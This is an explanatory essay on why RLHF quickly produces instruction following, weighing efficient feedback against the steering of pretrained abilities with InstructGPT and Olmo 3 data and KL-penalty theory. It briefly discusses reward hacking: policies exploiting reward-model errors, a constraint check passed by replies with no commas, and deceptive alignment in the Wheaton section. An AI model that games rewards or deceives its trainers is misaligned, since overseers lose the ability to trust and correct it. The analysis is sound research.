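# How quickly RLHF produces instruction following, and how much of that speed comes from pretraining

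## The question, the training stages and the two explanations

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its responses. People compare responses, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and reinforcement learning then shifts the language model towards responses that the second model scores highly. The method became famous when OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. RLHF comes after pretraining, which is by far the larger part of the work and teaches the model to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across trillions of tokens of text. A model fresh from pretraining, called a base model, holds a great deal of knowledge but is awkward to use, because it continues a text and does not reliably do what the text asks. A comparatively tiny amount of further training fixes this, and researchers disagree about why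 so little is enough.

OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), which announced the RLHF-trained model InstructGPT, compares its response with that of the base model, GPT-3, to a request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences. GPT-3 wrote more requests, including ones to explain the theory of gravity, the big bang and evolution to a six-year-old, while InstructGPT began the explanation. GPT-3's output is a reasonable prediction, since a page that contains one such prompt may well be a list of them.

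The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives a second pair of outputs to compare. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", Llama 3.1 405B Base supplies George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order, a gambling law and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, an assistant model, names Bush, gives the dates of the presidency and stops. The base model could plainly produce the fact, and the outputs differ in what surrounds it. The moon landing example is less clear, because GPT-3 responded with a list of prompts, which doesn't show whether it could have given a decent explanation at all.

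### From base model to assistant

Most recipes run the training stages in much the same order. *Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute for AI's account of an openly documented model family, describes pretraining, midtraining, an extension to longer texts, supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning, in that order. Midtraining is a late part of base-model training that uses selected data, often including question-and-answer or instruction text. A model is still called a base model after midtraining, so a base model may already have been trained on instructions.

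Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses the same loss function as pretraining but different data. The model sees an instruction x and a written response y, and training minimises the average of −log p(y | x) over the examples. The loss covers only the response, so the model learns to produce answers rather than to predict users' questions. A fixed template marks where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. *Instruction Fine-Tuning*, a chapter of Lambert's *RLHF Book*, includes an exercise that trains the base version of OLMo 2 1B, a small model, on human-written examples and prints its responses every 50 steps. At step 0 the model rambles and repeats the prompt. After a few hundred steps, it answers the same prompts concisely and stops where it should.

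In the standard recipe, a model already answers requests before reinforcement learning begins. People often credit RLHF with teaching models to follow instructions, which gives the last stage credit for what the whole pipeline did. Anyone measuring the speed of learning has to specify which model they started from.

The next stage fits a reward model. People choose between two or more responses to the same prompt, and the reward model learns to assign a single score r(x, y) to each response y to prompt x. In the usual Bradley-Terry formulation, the probability that people prefer response a to response b is σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)), where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Only differences in score matter, so training raises the score of the chosen response relative to the rejected one.

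Reinforcement learning comes last. The model, now called the policy and written π, receives a prompt and samples a complete response. The reward model scores it, and an update makes high-scoring responses more likely. The quantity to maximise is

E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π(· | x) ‖ π_ref(· | x) )

where the expectation runs over prompts and the policy's own responses, and π_ref is the model as it stood when this stage began. KL divergence is the average, over responses drawn from π, of log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)). It is zero if the two models behave identically and grows as they part. The constant β sets the price of moving away. As Lambert explains, the penalty exists because the reward model only approximates what people want, and a policy that chases its score too hard ends up exploiting its errors. One consequence is easy to miss. Since the objective charges for distance, a finished model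 that lies close to its starting point is partly a product of the design, and its closeness alone is poor evidence that only a small change was needed.

PPO and GRPO are two algorithms for the last stage. Both score the model's own samples, and GRPO compares each response with others sampled for the same prompt. DPO skips the separate reward model and trains directly on pairs of better and worse responses. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks the response without human judgement, for instance by comparing it with the known answer to a mathematics problem.

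Olmo 3 illustrates the scale of each training stage. According to *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026), the 7B model was pretrained on 5.93 trillion tokens, with another 150 billion for midtraining and long-context training, while post-training for the Olmo 3 family used 45 billion, less than 1% of the pretraining figure. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) followed the Olmo 3 procedure for its own models, using 2.1 million SFT examples and then 150,000 preference pairs. *WildTrace* (2026) re-ran the reinforcement learning stage of the 7B Instruct recipe for 450 steps.

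### What "fast" can mean

Reinforcement learning steps and pretraining steps have little in common, so 450 of the former can't be compared directly with the 1,907,359 steps in the first stage of training for OLMo 2 1B, the small model from the exercise above. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) lists settings for the same model in which one reinforcement learning step samples 16 responses to each of 48 prompts and makes two updates from the result. An episode is one sampled response with its reward, so each step contains 768 episodes. Ten steps would look instantaneous on a training curve, but they contain 480 prompts, 7,680 scored responses and 20 updates. Strictly, a training step is one update made from a batch of episodes, though logs often count a whole round of sampling as one step, as here.

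The number of human labels is a separate measure. A reward model needs human comparisons only while it is being trained, and it can then score any number of episodes without new labels. A run can therefore use few human labels but many samples. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses no human preference labels by construction, so the number of labels needed is useless for comparing it with RLHF.

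Compute is the fairest measure for comparing the training stages, but token counts understate how much of it reinforcement learning uses. The model must generate its responses one token at a time, which uses the hardware much less efficiently than reading existing text. Lambert's figures for DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model, avoid this problem because they are in GPU-hours, or hours of processor time. Reinforcement learning took 147,000 GPU-hours, about 5% of the 2.8 million used to pretrain the underlying model. That run taught long mathematical reasoning, a far more demanding target than answering politely. Developers chose the share of about 1% in lighter recipes, and they can choose a larger one.

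### Answering and constraint following

"Instruction following" covers at least two behaviours. Answering means responding to a request instead of continuing its text, as InstructGPT did with the moon landing. Constraint following means meeting exact conditions, such as a word limit or a ban on commas. Researchers usually measure answering by win rate, the share of prompts on which a judge prefers one model's response to another's. Tests of constraint following, such as IFEval and IFBench, use a program to check whether the response complied. IFBench uses constraints that were absent from training.

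There is no reason to expect a model to learn to answer prompts and to follow precise instructions at the same speed. A model can learn to answer a prompt instead of continuing it by shifting probability towards a kind of text it has read many times. Writing exactly 120 words requires keeping count, and people seldom state a length in their text and then keep to it. Olmo 3's developers evidently did not expect general chat data to teach precise instruction following. The dataset list that *Alignment Pretraining* reproduces has a separate category for it, with 136,833 SFT examples in its main set, compared with 302,406 from a collection of ordinary chats.

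A test can also fail to distinguish following an instruction from being good at a task. *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following* (2026) separates the two by giving a model the same input twice, once with the normal instruction and once with a clearly defined alternative, and scoring both responses against the original answer key. Under the alternative instruction, a "correct" answer means that the model gave its usual response instead of following the instruction. This design is useful for the whole subject because a model that answers every question well may be relying on a strong prior about what people usually want, and depending less on the wording of the request than it seems.

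### Two explanations

One explanation of the speed is that feedback trains the model efficiently. In SFT the model imitates someone else's text token by token, whereas in RLHF it produces its own responses and learns which were better, so training targets the mistakes it makes. The training signal also applies to the response as a whole and includes negative examples, which imitation lacks. Lambert adds that RLHF generalises far better across domains than instruction fine-tuning does. Jan Leike, then head of alignment at OpenAI, gave an example on the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2023. InstructGPT's training data was almost exclusively English, but the model also followed instructions in German, although it sometimes answered in English.

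One objection is that a reward carries very little information. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, each token of pretraining text can convey at most about 17 bits, so a 500-token passage can convey at most some 8,500. A pass-or-fail reward on a response of the same length conveys one bit. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), an essay that describes itself as speculative, replies that most of what next-token prediction teaches about a passage is irrelevant to whether the passage succeeds at a task, whereas all the information in the reward is relevant. In support, the essay cites strong gains in as few as ten steps. It also cites the experience that fine-tuning a model on its own successful responses, which gives a loss on every token, works less well than reinforcement learning on the same kind of material. If that is right, the objective contributes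 something that the data alone cannot. However, the essay reports this as practitioners' knowledge and describes no experiment.

The rival explanation is that the base model can already follow instructions and further training merely steers it into doing so. Pretraining text contains many questions followed by answers, and many requests followed by what was requested. A model that predicts such text well must have learned which responses fit which requests. But many other continuations are possible, and a list of further questions may be more likely than any single good answer. OpenAI argued in 2022 that the process "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had, citing the fact that it used less than 2% of the compute and data of pretraining. The conclusion may be right, but the small budget cannot establish it, because the small budget is what needs explaining.

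Better evidence comes from the probabilities that base models assign to responses. In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model, given an instruction, assigns a higher probability to a good response to it than to the response to another, random instruction. The base version of Llama-2-7B passed 80.4% of the time and the instruction-tuned version 77.4%. For OLMo-7B the figures were 74.5% and 74.3%. The models could therefore match responses to instructions before tuning, and tuning did not improve this. However, the base models had no tendency to rank a good response above text that is not a response. The test is also fairly coarse, since a model can pass on many pairs just by telling a recipe from a cover letter, and it shows very little about whether a model follows constraints when it answers.

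People often cite Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* as evidence for steering too. LoRA freezes a model's weights and trains a small set of added ones, and Thinking Machines found that even very small additions matched full training for reinforcement learning. So reinforcement learning makes only a small change to a model. That fits steering well, but it also fits the explanation that the training signal carries little information and the model learns from all of it.

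The steering explanation then splits into two versions, depending on where the ability came from. It may come from ordinary text, in which case any sufficiently good predictor of human writing would have it. Or it may come from instruction data that developers mixed into the pretraining corpus, in which case the model had already been through a form of instruction tuning before post-training began. Because of this difficulty, Hewitt and colleagues ran their experiments on both Llama-2-7B, whose corpus they could not vouch for, and an OLMo release whose developers had not intentionally included any instruction data. The results were similar. Some developers have since included such data deliberately. *UltraBERT* (2026) describes a text encoder (a model that fills in blanks instead of writing onwards) trained on a mixture with 2.5% instruction data, and credits that portion for the untuned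 model's ability to follow instructions to some extent. That 2.5% is 50 billion of UltraBERT's 2 trillion training tokens, more than the 45 billion that Olmo 3 used in all of its post-training.

The two sources also overlap. Part of UltraBERT's instruction data is ordinary human writing from StackExchange, a family of websites where people ask and answer questions.

The explanations make different predictions, which researchers can test in five ways. They can replace reinforcement learning with something that takes much less compute, such as a good prompt or a handful of examples. They can also apply reinforcement learning to weak base models, give rewards at random, train for much longer, or change the contents of the pretraining corpus.

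| Test | Feedback is an efficient teacher | Ability came from ordinary text | Ability came from instruction data in the corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap substitutes for RL | Fall well short | Come close | Come close, on models that saw such data |
| Weak base models | Still learn, more slowly | Gain little, having little to bring out | Gain in line with the instruction data they saw |
| Meaningless rewards | No gain | Some gain, if almost any push will do | Some gain, in certain model families only |
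| Longer training | Gains continue and include new abilities | Early plateau | Early plateau |
| Changed pretraining data | Speed changes little | Removing instruction data changes little | Removing instruction data slows learning sharply |

These are tendencies, and some of the tests separate the explanations better than others. The test with weak base models is probably the least decisive, because even a perfectly efficient training method that works by scoring samples needs an occasional good sample to reinforce, and a weak model may never produce one. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* accepts this and argues that reinforcement learning works only on strong base models, because it can cover only a short distance, though very precisely. On that account, midtraining serves to bring the model within range.

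That concession also shows how both explanations can be partly true. How efficient a training signal is depends on the model it starts from. One bit per response is enough to choose among behaviours the model already produces occasionally, but far too little to teach it English. The balance can also differ between behaviours within one training run, which may mostly bring out the model's existing ability to answer but mostly teach it to follow exact constraints. How much each contributes for a given behaviour and base model is still an open question that has to be settled by measurement.

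### Who has relied on the answer

Lambert built a general account of post-training on the steering view. Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training* compares the base model to a Formula 1 chassis, which the team gets at the start of the year and finds most of its speed in during the season. The example is OLMoE, a small open model whose average benchmark score rose from 35 to 48 when the developers changed little besides the post-training. But Lambert rejects the superficial alignment hypothesis, which claims that abilities come almost wholly from pretraining and that later training mainly selects a format. Lambert's reason is that reinforcement learning on mathematics changes far more than style. By the September 2026 edition of the textbook, Lambert had also narrowed the elicitation account, expecting it to hold only for lighter recipes and not for frontier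 models with compute-heavy post-training. OpenAI used the same idea in a safety programme. Its paper *Weak to strong generalization* examines whether a weak supervisor can train a stronger model. OpenAI hoped it could, on the premise that strong pretrained models only need help bringing out what they already know.

David Wheaton used the premise to argue that deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training so that it can pursue a different goal later, is less than 1% likely to arise by default. In his argument, the danger is that a model acquires its own goal before it understands the one its trainers intend, and so has a reason to deceive them. He considers that order unlikely because pretraining supplies concepts such as following directions and respecting ethical limits before the model pursues anything, so fine-tuning only has to direct the model toward them. The argument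 depends on this understanding coming early, and a long, heavy reinforcement learning stage gives goals more opportunity to form along the way. It also leaves out models that understand the intended goal but learn to pursue high ratings instead. Leike drew a more modest conclusion from the premise. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he said one reason for optimism was that language models know a great deal about people and are "in some sense a blank slate", which developers can fine-tune "with fairly little data". The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, objected that knowing what people want differs from caring about it. Leike agreed, and said that how to get models to care was the main question still to solve.

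## Published RLHF runs: steps, labels and compute

InstructGPT is a natural first case, although it dates from 2022, because OpenAI published enough of its settings to count its updates. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used a method that Ziegler and colleagues had used in 2019 to continue text in a chosen style and Stiennon and colleagues had used in 2020 to write summaries. They extended it to whatever OpenAI's customers asked for. Most of that was open-ended writing, with generation and brainstorming making up about 57% of the prompts.

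### InstructGPT's labels and updates

About 40 contractors supplied the human data. For SFT, they wrote responses to 12,725 training prompts, most of which they had also written. The prompts were less varied than that number suggests, because some instructions came with several worked examples, and the researchers made several training items from one such instruction by sampling different examples. The responses were short, averaging 38 tokens for contractors' prompts and 88 for customers' prompts. The demonstrations, including those held back for validation, total about 620,000 tokens, or a little under half a million words.

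For the reward model, the contractors ranked between four and nine responses to each of 33,207 prompts. A ranking of K responses contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so the rankings yield between 200,000 and 1.2 million comparisons before ties are removed. Pairs from the same prompt are strongly correlated, and the reward model overfitted in a single pass when the researchers shuffled all the pairs together as separate examples. They therefore kept all the pairs for one prompt in the same batch. At 64 prompts per batch, one pass takes about 520 updates.

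In a cross-validation test, reward models predicted the choices of contractors outside their training data 69.6% of the time, nearly as often as contractors agreed with one another (about 73%). But the reward model started as a 6B GPT-3 model with some fine-tuning on public language tasks before it was trained on any rankings. Pretraining also reduces the number of labels needed to learn human judgements, so a low label count is weak evidence that the feedback produced the instruction following.

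PPO used another 31,144 prompts, all from customers and none with human labels. The run lasted 256,000 episodes in batches of 512, or 500 rounds of sampling. Each batch was split into eight minibatches of 64, with one update per minibatch, for 4,000 updates in total. Each prompt came up about eight times on average.

Ouyang and colleagues report compute in petaflop/s-days (10^15 operations per second for one day). Pretraining GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, SFT took 4.9 and the PPO run took 60. SFT therefore used 0.13% as much compute as pretraining and PPO used 1.6%, which together give the "less than 2%" that OpenAI cited. These figures are for single training runs, and finding good settings took more compute.

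Much of the 60 petaflop/s-days went to further training on ordinary pretraining text. Early PPO runs had lowered the model's scores on standard language benchmarks, so the researchers combined each PPO update with an update on pretraining text, using eight pretraining examples for every episode. This doubled the training time and made little difference to which outputs the contractors preferred. If compute rose in proportion to time, the reinforcement learning itself used about 30 petaflop/s-days, or 0.8% of the compute used for pretraining.

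### How much of the change came before reinforcement learning

Contractors preferred the 175B InstructGPT to plain GPT-3 85% of the time. They also compared it with versions of GPT-3 improved by cheaper methods, without reinforcement learning, so their choices allow a rough estimate of how much of the improvement each of those methods produced.

One of these versions was GPT-3 with a few-shot prompt, a fixed prefix of examples that gets the model to answer questions. Two of the researchers each spent an hour trying prefixes on GPT-3, and they kept the prefix with the highest reward-model score. Another version was the SFT model. The last two were GPT-3 models, one fine-tuned on FLAN and the other on T0, which are collections of public language tasks with an instruction attached to each.

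Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the log-odds of a preference equal the difference between two models' scores, so an 85% win rate corresponds to a score gap of ln(0.85/0.15), or 1.73. The same conversion places every version on a scale from GPT-3 to InstructGPT.

| Version of 175B GPT-3 | Contractors preferred InstructGPT | Gap in log-odds | Share of the distance covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 85% | 1.73 | 0% |
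| T0 fine-tuning | 79% | 1.32 | 24% |
| FLAN fine-tuning | 78% | 1.27 | 27% |
| SFT on contractors' responses | 73.4% | 1.01 | 41% |
| Few-shot prompt | 71% | 0.90 | 48% |

These shares are approximate, because the margins of error on the SFT and few-shot figures overlap and the calculation assumes that people's preferences fit on a single scale. SFT scored higher than the few-shot prompt when Ouyang and colleagues measured all the models against a common baseline. Still, 40% to 50% of the distance seems to have needed no reinforcement learning, and an hour of writing prompts covered about as much of it as training on 12,725 demonstrations.

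A prefix changes none of GPT-3's weights, so any improvement it produces must come from abilities the model already had. This strongly supports the steering explanation for the first half of the distance. The second half is harder to interpret, because PPO may have taught the model something new or brought out responses that no short prefix could specify. Preferences also depend on tone, length and caution, so the gap between the SFT model and InstructGPT isn't purely a gap in instruction following.

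The SFT model in the table went through the demonstrations 16 times, but PPO started from a different model that had gone through them only twice, with 10% pretraining data mixed in. Ouyang and colleagues report that more passes improved human ratings, so PPO probably started from a weaker model than the one it beat, and may have improved that starting model by more than the table shows.

Contractors also preferred the 1.3B InstructGPT to the 175B GPT-3. The larger model surely held more knowledge, but it lost because it didn't use that knowledge to do what people asked. That favours steering too, since it shows that preference scores depend heavily on behaviour a small model can manage. However, a few thousand updates could have taught the small model this behaviour, so the result doesn't show that it was already there.

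### The wrong million examples

The FLAN and T0 models did worse than the SFT model despite training on far more data, winning 29.8% and 26.8% of comparisons against it. Ouyang and colleagues trained on about a million examples from each collection and, for both, chose the checkpoint after 896,000 examples, about 70 times the number of SFT prompts. The SFT model trained on its data repeatedly, so the ratio is about 4.4 if repeats are counted. More examples would hardly have helped, because FLAN's reward-model score had levelled off after about 400,000.

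The researchers blamed the mix of tasks. Public collections favour tasks that are easy to score automatically, such as classification and question answering, but these made up only about 18% of what customers wanted. The collections may also lack the variety of real requests.

*Olmo 3* contains a more recent version of the same result. Its developers took a base mix of 100,000 SFT examples, added one kind of data at a time and trained an OLMo 2 model on each mixture. Answering well and obeying exact constraints evidently improved with different data. The base mix scored 5.8 on AlpacaEval, in which a language model judges responses to everyday requests. Adding FLAN did not change that score, while adding WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, raised it to 19.2. Data on precise instructions did not improve AlpacaEval either, but it raised the score on IFEval, which tests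 exact constraints, from 61.7 to 74.1. WildChat lowered the IFEval score slightly.

Fine-tuning on 13,000 demonstrations produced a better instruction follower than fine-tuning on a million examples of varied tasks. The larger set should have won if fine-tuning had to build the ability from nothing, so the result suggests that fine-tuning data mostly determines which of the model's many possible behaviours it produces. In FLAN's case, that behaviour is giving short answers to benchmark questions. The InstructGPT comparison is biased towards SFT, however, because the test prompts came from the same kind of customer as some of the training data, and the same pool of contractors wrote the demonstrations and judged the results. A second group of contractors, who had supplied no training data, gave similar rankings. These results don't show whether reinforcement learning is efficient, since FLAN,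 T0 and SFT all work by imitation.

### French frogs and Python lists

More than 96% of InstructGPT's training data was in English, and the share may have been above 99%, because the language classifier made mistakes. Besides the German that Leike mentioned, the model followed some instructions in French and Swedish. When asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece, GPT-3 replied with three more story ideas, while InstructGPT wrote the story in French. Given a similar request in Swedish, InstructGPT wrote the story mostly in English but left in *groda*, the Swedish word for frog.

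Code was also rare in the training data, and InstructGPT answered questions about it more reliably than GPT-3. When asked the purpose of the list C in a short Python function, GPT-3 responded with four multiple-choice options, though it answered the question in about half of repeated attempts. InstructGPT answered directly but not quite correctly.

The French and the Python must have come from pretraining, as the labels contained almost none of either. Feedback seems to have strengthened a general tendency to respond, which then applied to everything the model could already do. The Swedish story shows a limit to that transfer. Training on English responses had apparently also taught the model to answer in English, which it sometimes did even when the request was in another language. The researchers picked these prompts to illustrate the behaviour and did not measure how often it occurred.

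InstructGPT obeyed explicit constraints, such as a limit of two paragraphs, more often than GPT-3, but its performance dropped when a prompt combined several constraints or required a set number of sentences. About a quarter of the annotated prompts for SFT and the reward model contained an explicit constraint, so the data had plenty of examples. The same labels and 4,000 updates got the model to answer a broad range of prompts, even in languages the labels barely covered, but left it unreliable at counting sentences. Steering existing abilities explains the broad answering well, but counting sentences looks more like a skill that the model had yet to learn.

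### When a run stops early

If RLHF training continues too long, the reward model's score keeps rising while the quality that people see levels off and then falls. Lambert calls this over-optimisation, and the KL penalty is meant to limit it. A short run is therefore not always evidence of fast learning, because the trainers may have stopped when the reward became unreliable.

In InstructGPT's tuning experiments, contractors gave the best ratings when β, which sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model, was about 0.01 to 0.02. Results were poor at 0, which removed the penalty, and at 2, which held the model too close to its starting point.

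Ouyang and colleagues also trained 1.3B models for more than 256,000 episodes, but this did not help. In runs of 512,000 episodes, scores on two reading-comprehension benchmarks started above GPT-3's and ended slightly below them. The researchers left open whether longer training would help with a larger model or more prompts. The 256,000 figure is only an upper bound on how many episodes the gains took. They may have flattened after 50,000, for example, but the published win rates compare finished models and so don't show when this happened.

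DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but it has a similar limit because a fixed set of preference pairs is also an imperfect guide to what people want. *Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation* (2025) reports that the AlpacaEval 2 win rate of SimPO, a relative of DPO, fell from an early peak of about 37% to between 5% and 20%. DPO reached the highest single win rate in the comparison, but only with a carefully tuned β and with somewhat lower scores on other benchmarks. The paper proposes a competing method and presents it as more stable, so these failures may be worse than a practitioner would see after careful tuning.

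Even when a program can check the reward exactly, a bad response can earn it, for example by containing no commas. *Olmo 3* reports that in reinforcement learning on verifiable constraints alone, higher IFEval scores went with lower AlpacaEval scores. Training on a mixture that included chat, with a language model as judge, kept both scores high.

### How much preference data is enough

*Olmo 3* gives one of the more useful measurements of when preference training stops improving performance. Its developers trained the Instruct model on different numbers of preference pairs and tested the results on several benchmarks. They built the pairs without human labels, using Qwen3 32B to write the preferred responses and the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B to write the rejected ones, on the assumption that the larger model's response would usually be better.

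AlpacaEval scores rose until about 75,000 to 100,000 pairs, after which more data left them flat or lowered them. Scores on ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, followed much the same pattern. Scores on AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics competition, were still improving when the other two began to decline. The developers therefore tuned the dataset size and trained on the amount that gave the best balance.

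The steering explanation predicts an early plateau, and AlpacaEval scores did level off early. Mathematics scores kept improving, which fits better with feedback that teaches, or at least strengthens, something more demanding. However, the plateau may also come from the data. Every pair teaches the model roughly the same thing, to write more like the large model and less like the small one. After 100,000 such pairs, the model may have little left to learn from them, even if it could still learn from better comparisons.

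*Optimizing LLMs with Direct Preferences* (2024) found a less regular curve when it trained models with DPO on increasing shares of a preference dataset and had a judge compare them with the starting model. Ties generally became rarer as the data grew, so the judge could tell the two apart more easily, but performance dipped at about 60% of the data and levelled off near 100%. The dip is a reason not to read too much into any single point where a curve seems to turn.

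*GAW-PO* (2026) trained the SFT version of Olmo 3 7B Instruct on about 209,000 of the same project's preference pairs, using 128 pairs per update. At that batch size, the AlpacaEval score would peak after roughly 590 to 780 updates. That is fewer than InstructGPT's 4,000, although PPO also required the model to write every response.

| Run | Starting model | Labels or examples | Updates | Where gains flattened |
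|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT's SFT baseline, Ouyang and colleagues | GPT-3, no fine-tuning | 12,725 prompts with demonstrations | About 25,000, in batches of 8 | Validation loss worsened after one pass, but human ratings kept improving |
| FLAN baseline, Ouyang and colleagues | GPT-3, no fine-tuning | About 1 million task examples | 14,000 to the chosen checkpoint | About 6,250 updates, by reward-model score |
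| InstructGPT with PPO, Ouyang and colleagues | GPT-3 after two passes of SFT | Human rankings for 33,207 prompts | 4,000, from 256,000 episodes | By 256,000 episodes at 1.3B |
| Olmo 3 7B Instruct with DPO, *Olmo 3* | SFT model | 259,922 prompts with model-written pairs | About 2,000 at 128 pairs each | 75,000 to 100,000 pairs on AlpacaEval, later on AIME |
| Token-weighted preference training, *GAW-PO* | Olmo 3 7B Instruct after SFT | About 209,000 model-written pairs | About 1,630 | Fixed at one pass |

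Even the later Olmo 3 runs improved a lot on AlpacaEval after SFT. The 7B Instruct model scored 21.8 after SFT on more than two million examples. Preference training, a far smaller stage with a couple of thousand updates on comparisons, roughly doubled the score to 43.3. Reinforcement learning then lowered it slightly, to 40.9, while raising other scores. The 32B model scored 42.2, 69.7 and 59.8 after the same three stages.

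### What comparisons add to imitation

One experiment in *Olmo 3* separates the effect of comparisons from the effect of seeing good responses. It used a 7B development version of Olmo 3 Think, the model that reasons at length before it answers. Further SFT on the preferred responses lowered the model's average across ten benchmarks from 70.3 to 64.5. DPO on the same responses, each paired with a much worse one, raised the average to 72.9. The developers suspect that the preferred responses were weaker than the model's earlier training data, so imitating them no longer helped, but that the contrast with worse responses was still informative.

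This is good evidence that feedback teaches efficiently, and it is hard to explain by formatting alone, since both methods trained on the same preferred text. But the gains were mostly in mathematics and code. The IFEval score fell from 79.7 to 75.2 under DPO, so the experiment provides little support for using preference pairs to teach constraints.

The contrast between preferred and rejected responses also mattered more than the quality of the responses. When the developers updated an older recipe with better response-writing models and a better judge, an Instruct development model averaged 55.4, compared with 55.5 using the old data. Nearly every response was now good, so the responses in each pair differed little. Deliberately including weak models and rejecting the worst response raised the average to 57.4, and combining these pairs with the large-model-against-small-model ones raised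 it to 60.4. Two runs with the same number of labels may therefore give their models very different amounts of information.

### The bill in 2025

Preference training took an even smaller share of total compute for Olmo 3 Think 32B than for InstructGPT. Olmo's first pretraining stage used 512 GPUs for about 9.5 days and 1,024 for another 35, or about 977,000 GPU-hours. For SFT, the team tried four learning rates, each on 256 GPUs for 36 hours. Each attempt therefore used about 9,200 GPU-hours, or 0.9% of that pretraining stage. A full sweep of learning rates for DPO took about 18 hours with 64 GPUs per job, so one job used at most 1,152 GPU-hours, or about 0.1% of the same stage.

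InstructGPT's reinforcement learning used 12 times as much compute as its SFT, but Olmo 3 Think's SFT used more than its DPO. This is because DPO doesn't generate text during training, and the SFT used long reasoning traces instead of 38-token answers. The DPO figure also excludes the compute used by the Qwen models that wrote the preference pairs. Reinforcement learning for reasoning still took a lot of compute, and a later 21-day extension on 224 GPUs used about 12% as much as pretraining. The original post-training took about 9 of 56 calendar days, mostly because the team had to repeat runs to find good settings and evaluate the results.

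### The missing comparison

Every preference-training run in the table begins after SFT, so the 600, 2,000 or 4,000 updates measure how quickly feedback improves a model that already answers. Ouyang and colleagues varied the starting point for PPO, training on the demonstrations for one or two passes and adding 0%, 10% or 50% pretraining data. The results differed little, though 10% had a modest advantage. All of these starting models were trained on the demonstrations, so the experiment did not measure PPO without that training.

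The larger gap is in pretraining data, since none of the runs repeats the same feedback on base models trained on different text. InstructGPT's three sizes all came from the GPT-3 family. Olmo 3's developers added instruction data and reasoning traces to midtraining to prepare the model for later training. Its gains may have plateaued early, at 75,000 to 100,000 preference pairs, because preference data works quickly or because the base model had already learned some instruction following in midtraining. Distinguishing these explanations would require giving the same SFT and preference pairs to a second base model trained without the instruction data and reasoning traces.

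## Theory: why a little feedback can be enough if good answers are already likely

The objective that RLHF maximises has an exact solution that depends directly on the starting model's probabilities, so we can calculate how much the starting point should matter even without a second base model.

### The exact solution

For a prompt x, the objective is the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from the starting model π_ref. Define a new policy by

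π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives r(x, y) = β log(π*(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x). When this replaces r in the objective, the π_ref terms cancel and leave

β log Z(x) − β · KL(π(· | x) ‖ π*(· | x))

The first term doesn't depend on π, and the KL divergence is smallest when π equals π*, so π* is the best possible policy. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes the same short proof.

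The best policy is therefore the old one with each response reweighted by exp(r/β). Two responses with equal rewards keep their old relative odds, so pretraining still determines any behavior that doesn't affect the reward.

In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) interpret the formula as a Bayesian update. The starting model is the prior, exp(r/β) is the evidence, and π* is the posterior, which training approximates. They point out that without the KL penalty, the best policy would give only the top-scoring response, even if the reward perfectly measured what people want.

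If the starting model gives a response zero probability, exact reweighting leaves it at zero in the posterior, because zero times any weight is zero. In practice, language models give every sequence of tokens some probability, however tiny, so the size of that probability is what matters.

Suppose a response earns 1 if it does what the prompt asks and 0 if it doesn't, and the starting model complies 10% of the time. Raising that to 90% means multiplying the odds by 81, which requires β = 0.23. If the model starts out complying one time in a million, the odds must be multiplied by 9 million, which requires β = 0.06, a penalty about a quarter as strong. This small change in β understates how hard it is to train a rare behaviour, because the formula assumes that the trainer already knows the reward of every response and leaves out the work of finding the good ones.

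Real runs probably stop well short of this optimum. One extra point of reward is enough for people to prefer a response 73% of the time. At β = 0.02, which is within the range where InstructGPT worked best, that point would multiply the response's odds by e^50, or about 5 × 10^21. A model at that optimum would write almost nothing except the responses the reward model scores highest.

The formula also suggests why early gains in reward require little change from the starting model. Korbak and colleagues mention a pattern that their account doesn't yet explain: in experiments by Bai and colleagues, reward rose roughly in line with the square root of the KL divergence. The formula produces the same pattern if the rewards of the starting model's responses follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s. Reweighting then raises the average by s²/β at a KL divergence of s²/(2β²), so the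 gain is s√(2 · KL). The first nat of divergence raises the average reward by about 1.4 standard deviations, and doubling that gain takes four nats in total. This compares ideal policies at different penalties, though, and a training run may take a less efficient path.

### A short distance can still mean a long search

Suppose the starting model shows some behaviour with probability p and the trainer wants it every time. The smallest change that achieves this, measured by KL divergence, is to remove every response without the behaviour and multiply the probabilities of the remaining responses by 1/p. The log-ratio of new to old probability is then −ln p for each remaining response, so the KL divergence is −ln p nats. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) derives this for a procedure that samples until a response is good enough,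 which takes 1/p attempts on average.

| Starting probability | KL divergence to make it certain | Average samples to first success | Chance of a success in 16 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.3 nats | 10 | 81% |
| 0.01 | 4.6 nats | 100 | 15% |
| 0.001 | 6.9 nats | 1,000 | 1.6% |
| One in a million | 13.8 nats | 1,000,000 | 0.0016% |

Between the top and bottom rows, the distance grows sixfold and the search grows 100,000-fold. This is the main reason to expect feedback to work quickly on behaviours a model already shows sometimes, and hardly at all on very rare ones.

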